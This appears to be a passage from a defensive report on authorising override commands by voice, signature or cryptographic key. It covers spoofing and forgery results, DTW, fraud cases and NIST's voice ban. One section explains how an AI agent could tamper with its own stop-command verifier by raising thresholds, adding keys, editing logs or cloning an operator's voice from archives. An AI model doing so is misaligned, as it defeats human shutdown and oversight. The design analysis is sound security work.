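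An organisation that uses voice overrides chooses the microphones, the radio link and the command words, so it can retrain the detector on all of them. It does not control which speech generator or loudspeaker an attacker uses, so it would need to keep adding new ones to its tests. It would also have to check how often the retrained detector rejects the organisation's own operators, especially before letting it block a stop command.

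Short commands make detection harder. A spoken "Stop" gives a detector about one second of audio to search for traces that the best systems already miss in longer speech. The ASVspoof 5 test recordings lasted 4 to 10 seconds, and the two ASVspoof 5 baseline detectors require 4 seconds of audio. Recordings in the three replay collections averaged between about 4.5 and 9 seconds.

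## Verifying a signature from its movement, and resisting forgery

Anyone within earshot can record an operator's voice, but a signature on a contract shows very little about how fast the pen moved or how hard it pressed. A dynamic signature check uses this information, so it should resist a forger who has only the finished image. How well it resists forgery depends on what the software measures and what else the forger has seen.

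### What a tablet records

A signing tablet reports the pen's position at short intervals, usually along with its pressure. Alonso-Fernandez, Fierrez-Aguilar and colleagues (2022), in *On-Line Signature Verification Using Tablet PC*, a study first presented in 2005, give these values for the start of one signature:

| Time (ms) | x | y | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2454 | 3928 | 24 |
| 7.4 | 2441 | 3948 | 54 |
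| 15.0 | 2430 | 3960 | 85 |
| 22.5 | 2419 | 3964 | 116 |
| 30.0 | 2408 | 3964 | 132 |

The tablet took about 131 samples a second, which is ample because the hand movements in signing contain little above 20 to 30 hertz. *K-Nearest Neighbour and Dynamic Time Warping for Online Signature Verification* (Saleem and Kovari, 2021) mentions that some devices also record azimuth, the direction in which the pen leans, and altitude, its angle to the surface. A finger on a touchscreen usually gives only position and time.

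Software calculates further measurements, such as speed, from these values. Between the first two rows, the pen moved √(13² + 20²) ≈ 23.9 units in 7.4 milliseconds, or about 3.2 units per millisecond. Between the last two, it moved 11 units in 7.5 milliseconds, or about 1.5 units per millisecond. The pen therefore slowed by more than half while the pressure rose. A forger looking at the finished line would have to guess both changes.

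A forger who guesses correctly still has to reproduce the movement. The owner signs quickly, from habit, but someone copying an unfamiliar shape has to steer the pen, which tends to make the line slow and shaky. Writing faster makes the shape less accurate. Ferrer, Diaz and colleagues (2018), in *A Biometric Attack Case based on Signature Synthesis*, note that well-trained forgers can copy the path accurately but usually fail to match its speed.

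Researchers distinguish a skilled forgery, made by someone who has seen the signature or watched its owner write it, from a random forgery, in which someone writes their own signature while claiming to be the owner. In *GAFSV-Net*, Singhal and Sundaram (2026) measured how much movement helps against each. A network that received only an image of the pen's path had an equal error rate (EER) of 2.0% for random forgeries but 15.7% for skilled ones. Their full system, which uses speed, direction and changes in pressure, lowered the EER for skilled forgeries to 6.0%. Shape is therefore nearly enough to tell two people's signatures apart, but protects much less against someone who is copying it.

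Speed was the most useful single measurement, with an EER of 8.2%, compared with 9.8% for changes in pressure and 10.4% for direction. Pressure readings also depend on the hardware. The two tablet computers in the 2005 study could report 256 pressure levels, but most values fell within a range of about 60, and including pressure did not always improve the results.

### Dynamic time warping

People do not sign at exactly the same pace each time, so comparing two recordings sample by sample gives misleading results. Dynamic time warping (DTW) solves this by stretching parts of either recording until the two line up as closely as possible. It must keep the samples in order and use all of them, but it can match one sample with several in the other recording.

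Suppose a reference signature consists of four heights, 1, 3, 4, 2. The owner signs again, starting a little more slowly, and produces 1, 1, 3, 4, 2. A forger produces 2, 2, 3, 3. Comparing the first four samples in order gives the genuine signature a total difference of 0 + 2 + 1 + 2 = 5 and the forgery 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4, so the forgery appears to be the closer match. DTW matches both of the owner's opening 1s with the single 1 in the reference. The remaining samples then line up exactly, so the genuine signature's total difference is 0.

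To find the cheapest alignment, the software fills in a grid. If *r*ᵢ is sample *i* of the reference and *q*ⱼ sample *j* of the new signature, each cell holds

*D*(*i*, *j*) = |*r*ᵢ − *q*ⱼ| + min{*D*(*i*−1, *j*), *D*(*i*, *j*−1), *D*(*i*−1, *j*−1)}.

In words, the cell adds the difference between the two samples to the cheapest way of reaching them. For the forgery the grid is:

| Reference | Forgery: 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
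|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The bottom right cell gives the total distance, 4. One alignment with this distance matches both 2s with the reference's 1, the first 3 with its 3, and the last 3 with both its 4 and its 2. The differences are 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1. Any threshold between 0 and 4 now separates the owner from the forger.

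The same flexibility can help a forger. Someone who draws the right heights at a third of the speed produces 1, 1, 1, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 2, 2, 2, which also has a DTW distance of 0. A system that uses DTW on positions alone can therefore accept a slow, careful copy. It also needs to compare speed or check how long the signature took.

### A recent system and its results

*Online Signature Verification Using Augmented Path Signature and T-Mamba* (Li and Yang, 2026) combines DTW with a neural network. The software first calculates twelve measurements for each moment of the signature. It then takes short windows, typically of 11 consecutive samples, and computes a path signature for each. "Path signature" is a mathematical term, unrelated to handwriting, for a set of numbers that describe how several quantities change together along a path.

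A pen that moves one unit right and then one unit up ends in the same place as a pen that moves up first and then right. The path signature distinguishes the two routes because its terms can be used to calculate the signed area between the path and a straight line joining its ends, which is +½ for the first route and −½ for the second. Even a short summary therefore retains some information about the order of the movements. Because path signatures ignore speed and absolute position, Li and Yang add the time and a fixed starting point to the data.

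The network then looks for patterns in the sequence of windows. Its first layers compare nearby moments. A later component, called Mamba, passes through the sequence while keeping a running memory *h*. In its simplest form the update is

*h*ₖ = (1 − *g*ₖ)*h*ₖ₋₁ + *g*ₖ*x*ₖ,

where *x*ₖ is the new input and *g*ₖ, between 0 and 1, determines how much of the memory it replaces. The network calculates *g*ₖ from the input itself, so it can learn to keep informative moments and skip others. Li and Yang run this component both forwards and backwards. DTW finally compares the resulting sequence with those from the owner's reference signatures.

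The system was tested on two standard signature collections. MCYT-100 has 100 writers, each with 25 genuine signatures and 25 skilled forgeries. DeepSignDB combines several older collections and has about 70,000 signatures from 1,526 writers, recorded on eight devices.

| Test | EER, individual thresholds | EER, one common threshold |
|---|---|---|
| MCYT-100, random forgeries | 0.04% | not reported |
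| MCYT-100, skilled forgeries | 0.56% | not reported |
| DeepSignDB, stylus | 0.76% | 2.44% |
| DeepSignDB, finger | 3.20% | 6.10% |

Removing the path signatures raised the EER for skilled forgeries on MCYT-100 considerably, to 0.93%. The error rates were higher for signatures drawn with a finger, probably because there is no pressure data and the movement is less consistent, so an organisation that wants signed commands should provide a stylus.

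### Why individual thresholds flatter a system

With the same signatures and software, the choice of threshold more than triples the stylus error rate, from 0.76% to 2.44%. An invented example shows how this happens. Each number in the example is the distance between a new signature and the writer's references, so a lower number means a better match.

| Writer | Genuine signatures | Forgeries |
|---|---|---|
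| A | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 7, 8 |
| B | 2, 3, 5 | 6, 7, 9 |

With a threshold of 3.5 for A and 5.5 for B, the system makes no errors. With a common threshold of 4.5, it accepts one of the six forgeries (one of A's signature, with a score of 4) and refuses one of the six genuine signatures (one of B's, with a score of 5), so both error rates are about 17%.

Choosing 3.5 for writer A, however, required knowing how forgeries of A's signature would score. Researchers have those forgeries in their test data, but an organisation enrolling an operator has several genuine signatures and no forgeries by the person who might later attack. It could ask colleagues to imitate the operator, but the threshold would then fit those colleagues' imitations. The system's owner can still adjust each person's threshold using genuine signatures alone, and Li and Yang already divide each score by a measure of how much the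 writer's reference signatures differ from one another. The gap in the table remains after that correction.

The effect is especially strong when each writer has few test signatures. On MCYT-100, five genuine signatures per writer serve as references, which leaves 20 genuine signatures and 25 forgeries for testing. Choosing a threshold that separates these 45 scores is much easier after seeing them than in advance.

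The common-threshold results are more realistic but still somewhat optimistic. An EER always uses a threshold chosen using the correct answers, and Li and Yang also picked the window length that worked best on each part of DeepSignDB.

A common threshold also makes recent progress look smaller. Li and Yang compared their system with the winner of a 2021 signature competition. The EER for a stylus fell by about a quarter with individual thresholds, from 1.00% to 0.76%, but only from 2.54% to 2.44% with a common threshold.

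### What the forger knows

"Skilled forgery" covers everything from a glance at a signature to hours with a recording. Alonso-Fernandez, Fierrez and colleagues (2009), in *Robustness of Signature Verification Systems to Imitators with Increasing Skills*, separate the possibilities by the forger's information:

- **Random:** the forger has no information and uses a different person's signature.
- **Blind:** the forger knows the owner's name but has not seen the signature.
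- **Static:** the forger has an image of the signature, and may practise from it or trace it.
- **Dynamic:** the forger has also seen the movement, in person, on video or in recorded pen data.
- **Regained:** the forger has only an image, but uses software to estimate the movement and then works from that estimate.

Two older studies from the same Spanish university show how much this information can matter. In *Anti-spoofing Evaluation of Dynamic Handwritten Signature Algorithms* (2014), Sanchez-Reillo, Amores-Duran and colleagues tested a manufacturer's verifier with its threshold set at the EER for ordinary impostors. That rate was 1.4% on the signing pad in the table. Volunteers could practise as often as they liked before submitting each forgery. In *Improving Presentation Attack Detection in Dynamic Handwritten Signature Biometrics* (2017), Sanchez Reillo, Quiros Sandoval and colleagues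 used similar levels with a DTW verifier, then added two simple checks.

| What the forger had | Forgeries accepted, 2014 | EER without checks, 2017 | EER with checks, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.4% | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| Five seconds with the image | 20.6% | 6.8% | 3.2% |
| The image in view throughout | 40.8% | 12.9% | 1.8% |
| The image to trace | 60.9% | 23.4% | 1.8% |
| One replay of the movement | 55.1% | 17.7% | 2.1% |
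| Replays at any speed | 61.3% | 19.5% | 2.0% |
| Replays at any speed, plus tracing | 81.3% | 33.4% | 1.7% |
| Only memory, up to a day later | not tested | 16.9–19.3% | 2.3–3.1% |

Without checks, tracing an image worked better than watching a replay, even though the image contained no information about speed. This seems to contradict the idea that movement protects a signature. The 2014 researchers wondered whether the verifier was really analysing the movement. DTW probably explains the 2017 figures, because it can stretch a slow tracing until it fits.

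The two added checks counted the strokes and measured how long the pen was on the surface, then compared both with the owner's averages at enrolment. Counting strokes alone slightly raised most of the error rates, but adding the time lowered them for forgeries written from memory, which the researchers regarded as the realistic case. The error rate for these forgeries fell from about 20% to below 3% in their summary, although two of the four results were 3.1%. The checks also raised the EER for ordinary impostors from 1.7% to 2.1%.

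The forgers made their forgeries before the checks existed, so they had no reason to match the owner's signing time. A forger who knew about the check might do better. An early forgery detector in the 2014 test was much less successful than these checks, wrongly flagging 7.1% of genuine signatures and catching only 15.7% of the forgeries.

The 2009 study used four levels of skill and a different kind of verifier, and its errors also rose as the forgers saw more of the movement. By 2019, *SynSig2Vec* (2019) could describe rejecting random forgeries as a solved problem and rejecting skilled ones as an open problem. Gonzalez-Garcia, Tolosana and colleagues (2023), in *Introduction to Presentation Attacks in Signature Biometrics and Recent Advances*, still found a large gap between the two. Their neural network had these EERs on a collection made for the 2021 competition:

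| Setting | Random forgeries | Skilled forgeries |
|---|---|---|
| Stylus in an office | 1.9% | 5.8% |
| Finger on the writer's own phone | 4.2% | 11.8% |

These skilled forgeries were difficult because the organisers had used software to select the best ones. The network had also learned only from stylus signatures, which explains part of the difference between the two rows. A simple DTW system did better against random forgeries in the office, with an EER of 1.0%, but much worse against skilled ones, at 16.8%.

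Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues also report that, at a stricter threshold where the network accepted 0.5% of a mixture of random and skilled forgeries, it refused about 20% of genuine signatures in the office and over 40% on phones. An owner who has time for a second attempt might tolerate the office rate, but probably not the phone rate.

### Signatures that are easier to forge

Average error rates don't show the large differences between writers. Sae-Bae, Memon and Sooraksa (2018), in *Distinctiveness, Complexity, and Repeatability of Online Signature Templates*, found that the same threshold could leave some people much less protected than others. They measure complexity by how often and how strongly the pen changes speed and direction. A forger has fewer details to reproduce when a signature has few such changes.

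In *An assessment of dynamic signature forgery creation methodology and accuracy*, Belem de Oliveira and Guest (2015) asked 15 volunteers to copy signatures from images and showed them a commercial verifier's match score after each attempt. The forgers generally improved over five attempts at simple signatures, which were mostly legible names, but their scores on complex ones were lower and changed erratically. Most attempts scored below 80 out of 100, but the study gives no scores for later genuine signatures, so it is unclear how many genuine signatures would have passed a threshold of 80.

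A command system can give forgers less help by reporting only whether it accepted the signature, as a voice check can. It could also ask an operator with a very simple signature to practise and enrol a different one.

Enrolling more signatures over several sessions also reduces errors. In the 2009 study, using twelve signatures from three sessions instead of four from one session cut the movement-based verifier's EER by 59% to 69%, depending on the forgers' skill. Most of the improvement came from spreading the signatures over several sessions rather than from collecting more of them. People sign more consistently within one sitting than they do over weeks, so a template from a single sitting captures too little of their normal variation. Singhal and Sundaram also found that using four references instead of one lowered the EER for skilled forgeries from 9.4% to 6.0%.

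### Why a forger's hand leaves no artefact

Someone who forges a signature by hand uses a living hand, an ordinary pen and the same tablet as the owner. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues point out that such an imitation involves the same interaction with the sensor as a genuine attempt. By contrast, a loudspeaker changes the sound of a recorded voice, and a rubber finger differs from skin.

A liveness detector would accept every handwritten forgery, because the forger is a living person. Evidence of forgery has to come from the movement itself, such as hesitation, tremor or an unusual duration, and it usually makes sense only in comparison with the owner's genuine signatures. A signature that takes six seconds may be suspicious for one person and normal for another. Voice spoofing detectors usually don't need to compare a recording with earlier ones from the same speaker.

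Having a person check the signature would not necessarily help. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which most people were relatively poor judges of whether handwriting was authentic, some people were much better forgers than others, and training could improve forgers' skill. A supervisor who looks at the signature on a screen should therefore only confirm that somebody signed, and leave the comparison to the software.

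The movement of a signature is the most useful information for a forger, so it makes sense to keep others from seeing it. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues recommend that people signing on phones shield themselves from onlookers. In a control room, the same advice would apply to cameras above the desk. Coworkers are harder to exclude, especially if the operator signs several orders a day.

### Stolen templates and replayed pen data

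A stolen template can help a signature forger more than a stolen voiceprint helps someone clone a voice. DTW compares a new signature with earlier ones sample by sample, so a traditional system has to keep the reference sequences. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues note that many such systems store the pen's coordinates without additional protection. Anyone who steals these coordinates has a recording of the movement and could use it to make very good forgeries.

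Newer systems can avoid storing the recording. Singhal and Sundaram reduce each signature to an embedding and average the embeddings from enrolment, much as voice systems do. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues describe a design that leaves the coordinates, and everything calculated directly from their changes, out of the template. Its error rates were in the same range as traditional systems'. The system's owner would still need to protect the remaining measurements, but a thief could not read the shape of the signature from them.

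Replaying a signature is less convenient than replaying a voice. A recorded voice can be played through a loudspeaker, but recorded pen data must either be inserted behind the sensor, as an injection attack, or drive a machine that holds a pen. Nobody signs identically twice, so a signature that exactly matches an earlier one is almost certainly a copy. A system could store past signatures and refuse exact duplicates, but slight changes to the data would defeat that check, so the connection between the tablet and the verifier also needs protection.

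Ferrer and colleagues tested a subtler injection attack, in which a person forged the signature by hand and software behind the sensor then altered the recording to make its movement look more natural. In tests on signatures from 132 people, this made a DTW verifier's results about 65% worse, but those of a verifier based on a different distance measure only about 7% worse. The difference suggests that the choice of verifier matters, though neither system included a modern neural network.

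### Machine-generated signatures and robots

Software can also create the pen movement itself. One established method models a rapid hand movement as a sum of overlapping strokes, each with a characteristic rise and fall in speed. *Human or Machine?* (2020) notes that earlier research had used this method to attack signature verifiers. The study tries to tell human from synthetic handwriting, and says it is the first to attempt this with computational models. Similar software can also help detect forgeries. *SynSig2Vec* describes training a verifier on synthetic signatures, which removes the need to collect skilled forgeries.

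Newer generators produce whole lines of writing. *DiffInk* (2025) reports that its generated pen trajectories overlap closely with real handwriting when a network's measurements of both are plotted together. The comparison used ordinary text and the generator's own network, so it does not show that a signature verifier would accept the generated writing, but it suggests that detectors should no longer rely on synthetic handwriting looking mechanical.

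A robot holding a pen could write a forged signature on the tablet without access to the system behind the sensor. The available figures come from *Robotic and Generative Adversarial Attacks in Offline Writer-independent Signature Verification* (2022), which tested a verifier that examined only images of finished signatures. Two robots each wrote 25 signatures for the attack, and an image generator produced additional forgeries.

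| Source of the forgery | Accepted before retraining | Accepted after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| First robot | 24% | 8% |
| Second robot | 32% | 12% |
| Image generator | about 30% | 4–5% |

The retraining used other forgeries from the same robots and generator, so the lower rates are weak evidence of how well the verifier would detect forgeries from a new machine. The samples were also small. The 12% for the second robot is three of 25 signatures, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 31%. The original verifier classified only 87% of human signatures correctly.

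A dynamic check should be harder for a robot to fool, because the robot would have to reproduce the owner's speed and pressure as well as the line. That protection depends on the attacker not having a recording of the owner signing. A robot working from stolen pen data could avoid the tremor and hesitation that expose human forgers. The timing check from 2017 would do little to stop it, because the recording includes the right duration.

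### Less evidence than for voice

Signature checks have lower published error rates against skilled imitators than voice checks have against clones, but their tests have been weaker. The ASVspoof 5 competition tested voice detectors on about 542,000 fakes from sixteen generation methods. DeepSignDB contains about 70,000 signatures, genuine and forged, and people wrote the forgeries by hand. Much of it also comes from older collections, so it cannot show how well verifiers detect signatures made by current generators.

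The forgers are usually volunteers with little to gain. In the 2009 study, each of the 133 writers had three forgers, who practised on paper for at most a minute before each set of imitations. In the 2005 tablet study, each participant forged other participants' signatures. In one collection that Sae-Bae and colleagues used, only two people made the forgeries described as highly skilled. A determined attacker could practise one operator's signature for weeks. The 81.3% acceptance rate from 2014 shows that even amateurs can do well with enough information, at least against a verifier that gives too little weight to movement.

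The small number of forgers also makes the results less certain than the number of signatures suggests, because 500 forgeries by one person show little about how well another forger would do. A better test would report each forger's results as well as the average, and would include a few people chosen for their skill at forgery. An organisation could do this on a small scale by fixing the verifier's threshold and then asking several colleagues to practise one another's signatures from recordings.

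Such a test should also use what the operators will write. The public collections consist of signatures, which people have practised for years. A handwritten command such as "halt" is a short and less familiar movement, with fewer distinctive features for the software to compare and fewer details for a forger to learn. Error rates measured on signatures are therefore probably too low for handwritten commands. Signing beneath a command shown on the screen is closer to what the collections contain.

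## What a biometric match does not prove about a command

A biometric match establishes whose voice or hand produced a sample, but gives little information about when, why or under what pressure the person produced it. Even a voice check that accepted every sample spoken by the operator and rejected all others would therefore accept some orders that the system should not carry out.

### Genuine samples, wrong orders

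A biometric match does not prove that a command is still current, even when nobody has attacked the system. For example, a drone operator radios "Land now" while the drone is over an empty field, but a faulty relay holds the message for four minutes and delivers it when the drone is over a road.

A speaker whose voice matches may not be giving an order. For example, an engineer beside a live microphone might tell a trainee, "If that gauge goes red, shut down pump two", and the software might act on only the last four words. A matching signature may not show that the signer approved the order it is attached to, because a tablet could display one order while the software behind it attaches the signature to another.

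A biometric match also does not prove that the operator is acting freely. If an intruder forces a plant operator to give the command to open a valve, the voice is live, the words are exact and the operator says them deliberately. NIST acknowledges that authentication can do virtually nothing about users who willingly help an attacker, and the same reasoning applies to users who help under threat.

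Finally, an operator may give a harmful order in good faith because they have been deceived. A false alarm on a control panel could lead an operator to shut down a healthy plant, and no check on the operator's identity would prevent it.

### The Fideuram fraud

In February 2026 Paolo Molesini, then chairman of the Italian private bank Fideuram, received a WhatsApp message that appeared to come from Carlo Messina, chief executive of its parent company Intesa Sanpaolo. The message asked for urgent help with an overseas transaction. Someone who appeared to be a senior partner at a prominent law firm then confirmed the instruction by phone. According to Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026), citing two unnamed sources, the callers had used AI to copy the lawyer's voice.

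Molesini told his finance department to arrange a series of transfers, mainly to accounts in China and Hong Kong. The fraudsters took €95 million. The authorities recovered roughly €53 million and about €36 million is still missing, which leaves about €6 million unexplained.

The cloned voice deceived a person, and neither Reuters nor Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026), which also describes fake emails, mentions voice-matching software. The case therefore doesn't show how often a cloned voice passes an automated check.

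The case is much better evidence about deception. The finance department received a genuine order from the chairman, who meant what he said and was under no reported threat. A perfect biometric check on Molesini would have approved every transfer. Checking the lawyer's call could have helped only if the bank had already enrolled the lawyer's voice and the clone had failed the comparison.

*The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (Xavier, 2025) lists earlier frauds of the same kind. In 2019 an employee of an energy firm's British subsidiary sent €220,000 after a call in the voice of the German chief executive. In 2020 a bank manager released $35 million to a caller who sounded like a client. In 2024 fraudsters in Hong Kong obtained about $25.6 million through a video meeting in which the victim was the only real participant. In each case someone treated a familiar voice or face as proof of identity.

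In a 2024 listening study that Xavier describes, participants recognised an AI-generated voice as artificial only about 60% of the time and mistook a clone for the real person about 80% of the time. Asking a colleague to listen in is therefore a weak substitute for an automated voice check.

### What the usual remedies cover

Organisations can add several safeguards to a biometric match. The table shows how far each one helps with the four problems.

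| Safeguard | Old or delayed order | Words not meant as this order | Coercion | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random phrase to repeat | Defeats stored recordings, but not live cloning | Helps if the phrase includes the order | No help | No help |
| Trusted microphone or tablet | Blocks recordings inserted behind the sensor, but not playback in the room | No help | No help | No help |
| Call back on a second channel | Helps | Helps if the caller repeats the order | Helps if the operator can speak freely | Helps only if the call reaches the supposed source of the request |
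| Cryptographic key that signs the order | Defeats reuse, and an expiry time defeats delay | Helps if the device holding the key displays the order | No help | No help |

### Random phrases

The system can display a few random words for the operator to read aloud, then check the words with speech recognition and the voice with the matcher. Pomcor's *Comments on the Recommended Use of Biometrics* (2017) describes this method as a way to detect replayed speech. Four words drawn from a list of 2,000 give 2,000⁴, or 16 trillion, possible phrases, so an attacker is very unlikely to have a recording of the right one. However, an attacker who can clone the operator's voice in real time can still produce the displayed words.

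An attacker may not need a cloned voice. Suppose someone submits a false order to a drone, and the system responds with the challenge phrase "amber kettle seventeen north". The attacker phones the operator, pretends to be technical support and asks them to say those four words to test the line. The attacker relays the call to the verifier, which receives the operator's live voice saying the right words at the right time.

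Including the order in the phrase makes this trick harder. An operator asked to say "Drone two, release the payload, amber kettle" has a chance to notice that something is wrong. But the longer phrase takes several seconds and the operator has to look at a screen, so it is better suited to redirecting a system than to an emergency stop.

### A trusted sensor

A trusted sensor protects against injection attacks. NIST lists several ways for a verifier to gain confidence in a sensor, including recognising a known device and checking signed information about it. If a central server makes the comparison, it must authenticate the sensor or the device that contains it before anyone gives a sample, and the sample must travel over a protected connection.

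Malware on the operator's device can undermine a biometric check. Pomcor first argued that a biometric check by a remote verifier, with attack detection, was the only remote method that malware on the user's device could not defeat, but it withdrew the claim in an update to the same comments. A compromised device can send the verifier a fake sample, and if the malware also controls the key that signs the sensor's data, it can sign that sample as genuine. The key is safer in separate hardware inside the sensor.

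A fixed microphone in a locked control room also has the advantage that an attacker has to get into the room to use it. However, it cannot distinguish a person's voice from sound played by a phone held in front of it, and operators in the field cannot use it.

### Calling back

Xavier recommends confirming any sensitive request over a separate channel, for example by phoning a number registered in advance. An attacker would then have to control both channels at once.

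The Fideuram case shows why the person checking has to choose the channel. Molesini heard from a second person on a second channel, but the fraudsters had placed that call. It also matters whom the bank calls. If the finance department had phoned Molesini, he would presumably have confirmed the order, because he believed in it. A call to Messina on a number the bank already had would have tested the claim the order depended on. For an override, this means checking the alarm or instruction behind the order as well as asking the operator to repeat it.

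NIST's rules for second channels, which were written for logins, exclude email and place extra conditions on the public telephone network. They also no longer allow a user to compare two codes and press "approve", because attackers would send repeated requests until the user approved one to make them stop. Instead, the user must transfer a code from one channel to the other. The code works once and expires within ten minutes.

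A fraudster can still talk someone into revealing the code, so NIST does not count these methods as resistant to phishing. The delay also limits their use. Waiting a few minutes would be acceptable before reversing a loan decision, but probably not while a drone is heading towards a building.

### Signing the exact order with a key

A digital signature offers the strongest protection against altered and reused orders. It is a code that the operator's device computes from a message using a private key, which is a long secret number, and it does not involve handwriting. Anyone with the matching public key can check the code but cannot produce a valid one for another message.

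NIST describes the basic exchange for logins, in which the verifier sends a one-time number, called a nonce, and the device returns a signed message. Including the order in the message extends the method to commands. In this example, the operator has a handheld device with a small screen and a fingerprint reader:

1. The operator enters an order at a console: drone 2, land at the north pad.
2. The verifier, a separate computer that decides which orders to accept, generates a fresh nonce. It sends this to the operator's device with the order and an expiry time, perhaps 30 seconds away.
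3. The device displays the order on its own screen, and the operator reads it.
4. The operator touches the fingerprint reader. The device compares the print with its stored template, and a match unlocks the private key for one signature. The device then erases the new fingerprint sample.
5. The device signs the operator's name, the order, the nonce and the expiry time as a single message, and returns the signature.
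6. The verifier checks the signature with the operator's public key. It also checks that the order is unchanged, that nobody has used the nonce before, that time remains and that this operator may give this order.
7. If everything is correct, the verifier marks the nonce as used and sends the order to the drone with its expiry time.

In symbols, if *k* is the private key and *K* the public key, the device computes

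σ = Sign(*k*, *M*), where *M* = (operator, order, nonce, expiry time),

and the verifier accepts only if Verify(*K*, *M*, σ) succeeds. Changing "drone 2" to "drone 3" changes *M*, so the old signature no longer fits. Replaying the whole message fails because the verifier has already used the nonce. The delayed "Land now" also fails if the drone checks the expiry time when the order arrives, which requires it to have a reasonably accurate clock.

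The nonce must be long enough not to repeat by accident. NIST requires at least 64 bits, which allows 2⁶⁴ values. After *m* random nonces, the chance that any two match is about *m*²/2⁶⁵. A verifier that issued 1,000 a day for ten years would have about a 1 in 2.8 million chance of a repeat.

Here, the fingerprint only unlocks the key and never reaches the verifier. An attacker who has cloned the operator's voice or obtained a perfect image of the fingerprint still cannot sign anything without the device.

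### Where a signed order can still fail

The display in step 3 is easy to leave out, and many security keys have only a button. If malware on the console shows "land" but sends "release the payload" to such a key, the operator will sign the wrong order. The signature then proves that the operator pressed the button, but not which order the operator read.

Replacing a lost key is another weak point, and NIST warns about account recovery in general. If an operator phones the help desk to report a broken device, and the help desk issues a new one because it recognises the voice, the override still depends on voice. NIST considers it essential that nobody can use one authentication factor to obtain a different one.

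A key does not protect against orders from an operator who is under threat or has been deceived. Safeguards against coercion and deception have to limit what an order can do, whoever gives it. Fideuram recovered more than half its money because it quickly noticed irregularities in the transfers that had nothing to do with the chairman's identity. Similarly, a drone could be programmed not to land on a road, or a plant could delay an unusual order by ten minutes so that somebody can cancel it.

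An organisation can also require a second person's approval, or give operators a duress phrase that appears to work normally but silently raises an alarm. The phrase works only if a frightened person remembers it and the attacker does not know about it. A waiting period would be dangerous for a stop command, though an attacker usually gains least by forcing a stop.

### Keeping the verifier out of the system's reach

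These checks offer little protection if the system receiving the command can change them. An AI agent with administrative access to the server that runs its voice check could raise the match threshold until the check rejected every attempt to stop the agent. To the operator, this would look like a bad microphone. An automated attempt to reduce false acceptances could have the same result, even if the agent had no hostile aim.

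The agent could also add a new voice or key to the list of authorised ones. NIST calls this unauthorised binding when an attacker does it to a user's account. Logs might not show the change if the agent could edit them too.

A voiceprint template needs protection against both modification and disclosure. A public key, as NIST notes, needs protection against modification but not disclosure, because reading it does not help anyone forge a signature. Replacing a voiceprint lets in another speaker, and reading it gives an attacker something to measure clones against. A system that controlled the verifier could test any number of clones and keep the one with the best score.

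A robot that stores every spoken order for debugging gradually collects the recordings a speech generator needs to imitate its operator's voice, and this risk is easy to overlook. An AI system that can read the archive and produce speech could issue an order in that voice or approve its own request. The archive should therefore be stored on equipment the robot cannot access, and some recordings may not be worth keeping.

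A sound arrangement puts the verifier on separate hardware with separate administrators, and the commanded system receives only orders the verifier has approved. For a stop command, the verifier should also control something the system cannot block, such as its power supply or the credentials it needs to operate. NIST recommends making biometric comparisons locally because an attack on a central verifier can affect many people at once. For an override, "locally" should mean on the operator's own device, not inside the machine the operator may need to stop.

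Separation adds a component that can break or lose its connection, so there should be a way to stop the system without that component. The case for separation rests on ordinary security reasoning, not on measurements of systems that interfered with their own overrides.

### The US guideline on voice

NIST's July 2025 guideline bars voice comparison without giving a reason alongside the ban. The change log lists the ban as new since the 2017 edition. For other biometrics, the guideline requires a physical authenticator and a non-biometric alternative. The device in the signing example would meet both conditions if the operator could also unlock the key with a PIN.

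The ban is narrower than its wording suggests. The guideline covers people who log in to government information systems over a network. According to the slides in NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines Rev 4* (2025), it sets requirements for federal agencies. It does not cover physical access to buildings or, without special approval, national security systems. Private organisations may adopt it voluntarily. A company that lets workers stop a factory robot by voice is therefore not violating the ban, although the reasons for it may still apply.

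NIST gives five reasons for restricting biometrics in general:

- The false match rate does not account for active impersonation.
- A biometric comparison gives a probability, whereas other factors give a definite answer.
- Few systems offer templates that their owner can revoke.
- Biometric characteristics are not secrets.
- Collecting them creates privacy risks, especially in a central store.

The first and fourth matter most for an override because they concern someone deliberately trying to pass as the operator. The second is weaker than it looks. Checking a cryptographic signature gives a definite answer, but it doesn't establish who is present, because a thief who has the key and its PIN passes every time.

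All five reasons apply to faces and fingerprints too, so they do not explain why NIST permits those and excludes voice. NIST requires presentation attack detection for faces and recommends it for fingerprints and irises. The August slides do not cover the voice ban. Most likely, NIST excluded voice because voice cloning has become cheap and detecting it is unreliable. EPIC, a US privacy organisation, similarly warned in comments on the draft that generative AI would make face and voice biometrics easier to spoof, and it recommended comparing biometrics on the user's own device. NIST still permits faces, and it does not say whether EPIC's comments influenced its decision.

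The ban names only voice. A dynamic signature would presumably fall under the general rules and would need a physical authenticator beside it.

### Should voice ever authorise an order?

The case against voice has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Other people can easily record a person's voice.
2. Software can copy a recorded voice well enough to pass a speaker check.
3. Spoofing detectors do not reliably recognise copies made by new methods or played through new equipment.
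4. Therefore, a voice should not authorise an order.

The first premise is true of almost anyone who speaks at work, and published tests of voice clones and detectors support the other two. None of those tests used a real command system, where the microphone is known and an attacker may have to be nearby, so the danger could be smaller in such a system.

The conclusion also needs the premise that whatever authorises an order should be hard for an outsider to produce. Even then, the argument only rules out accepting an order on voice alone. Voice might still be useful alongside something else.

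In principle, a biometric need not be secret if the system can establish that the sample is live. Faces support this, because they are at least as public as voices and NIST still allows them with attack detection. For voice, however, this argument relies on detectors whose reliability is in doubt under the third premise. A phone can measure the depth of a face with extra sensors, but an ordinary microphone measures only sound, which a loudspeaker can also produce. Defending voice on these grounds would require evidence that a particular detector works against new clones on the equipment in use.

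Another reply is that voice can add evidence to other factors. *To Do* (2024), from the US technology policy institute ITIF, recommends that regulators ban financial institutions from relying solely on voice, which would still allow it as one factor among several. NIST's ban is stricter because it excludes voice even when combined with a physical key.

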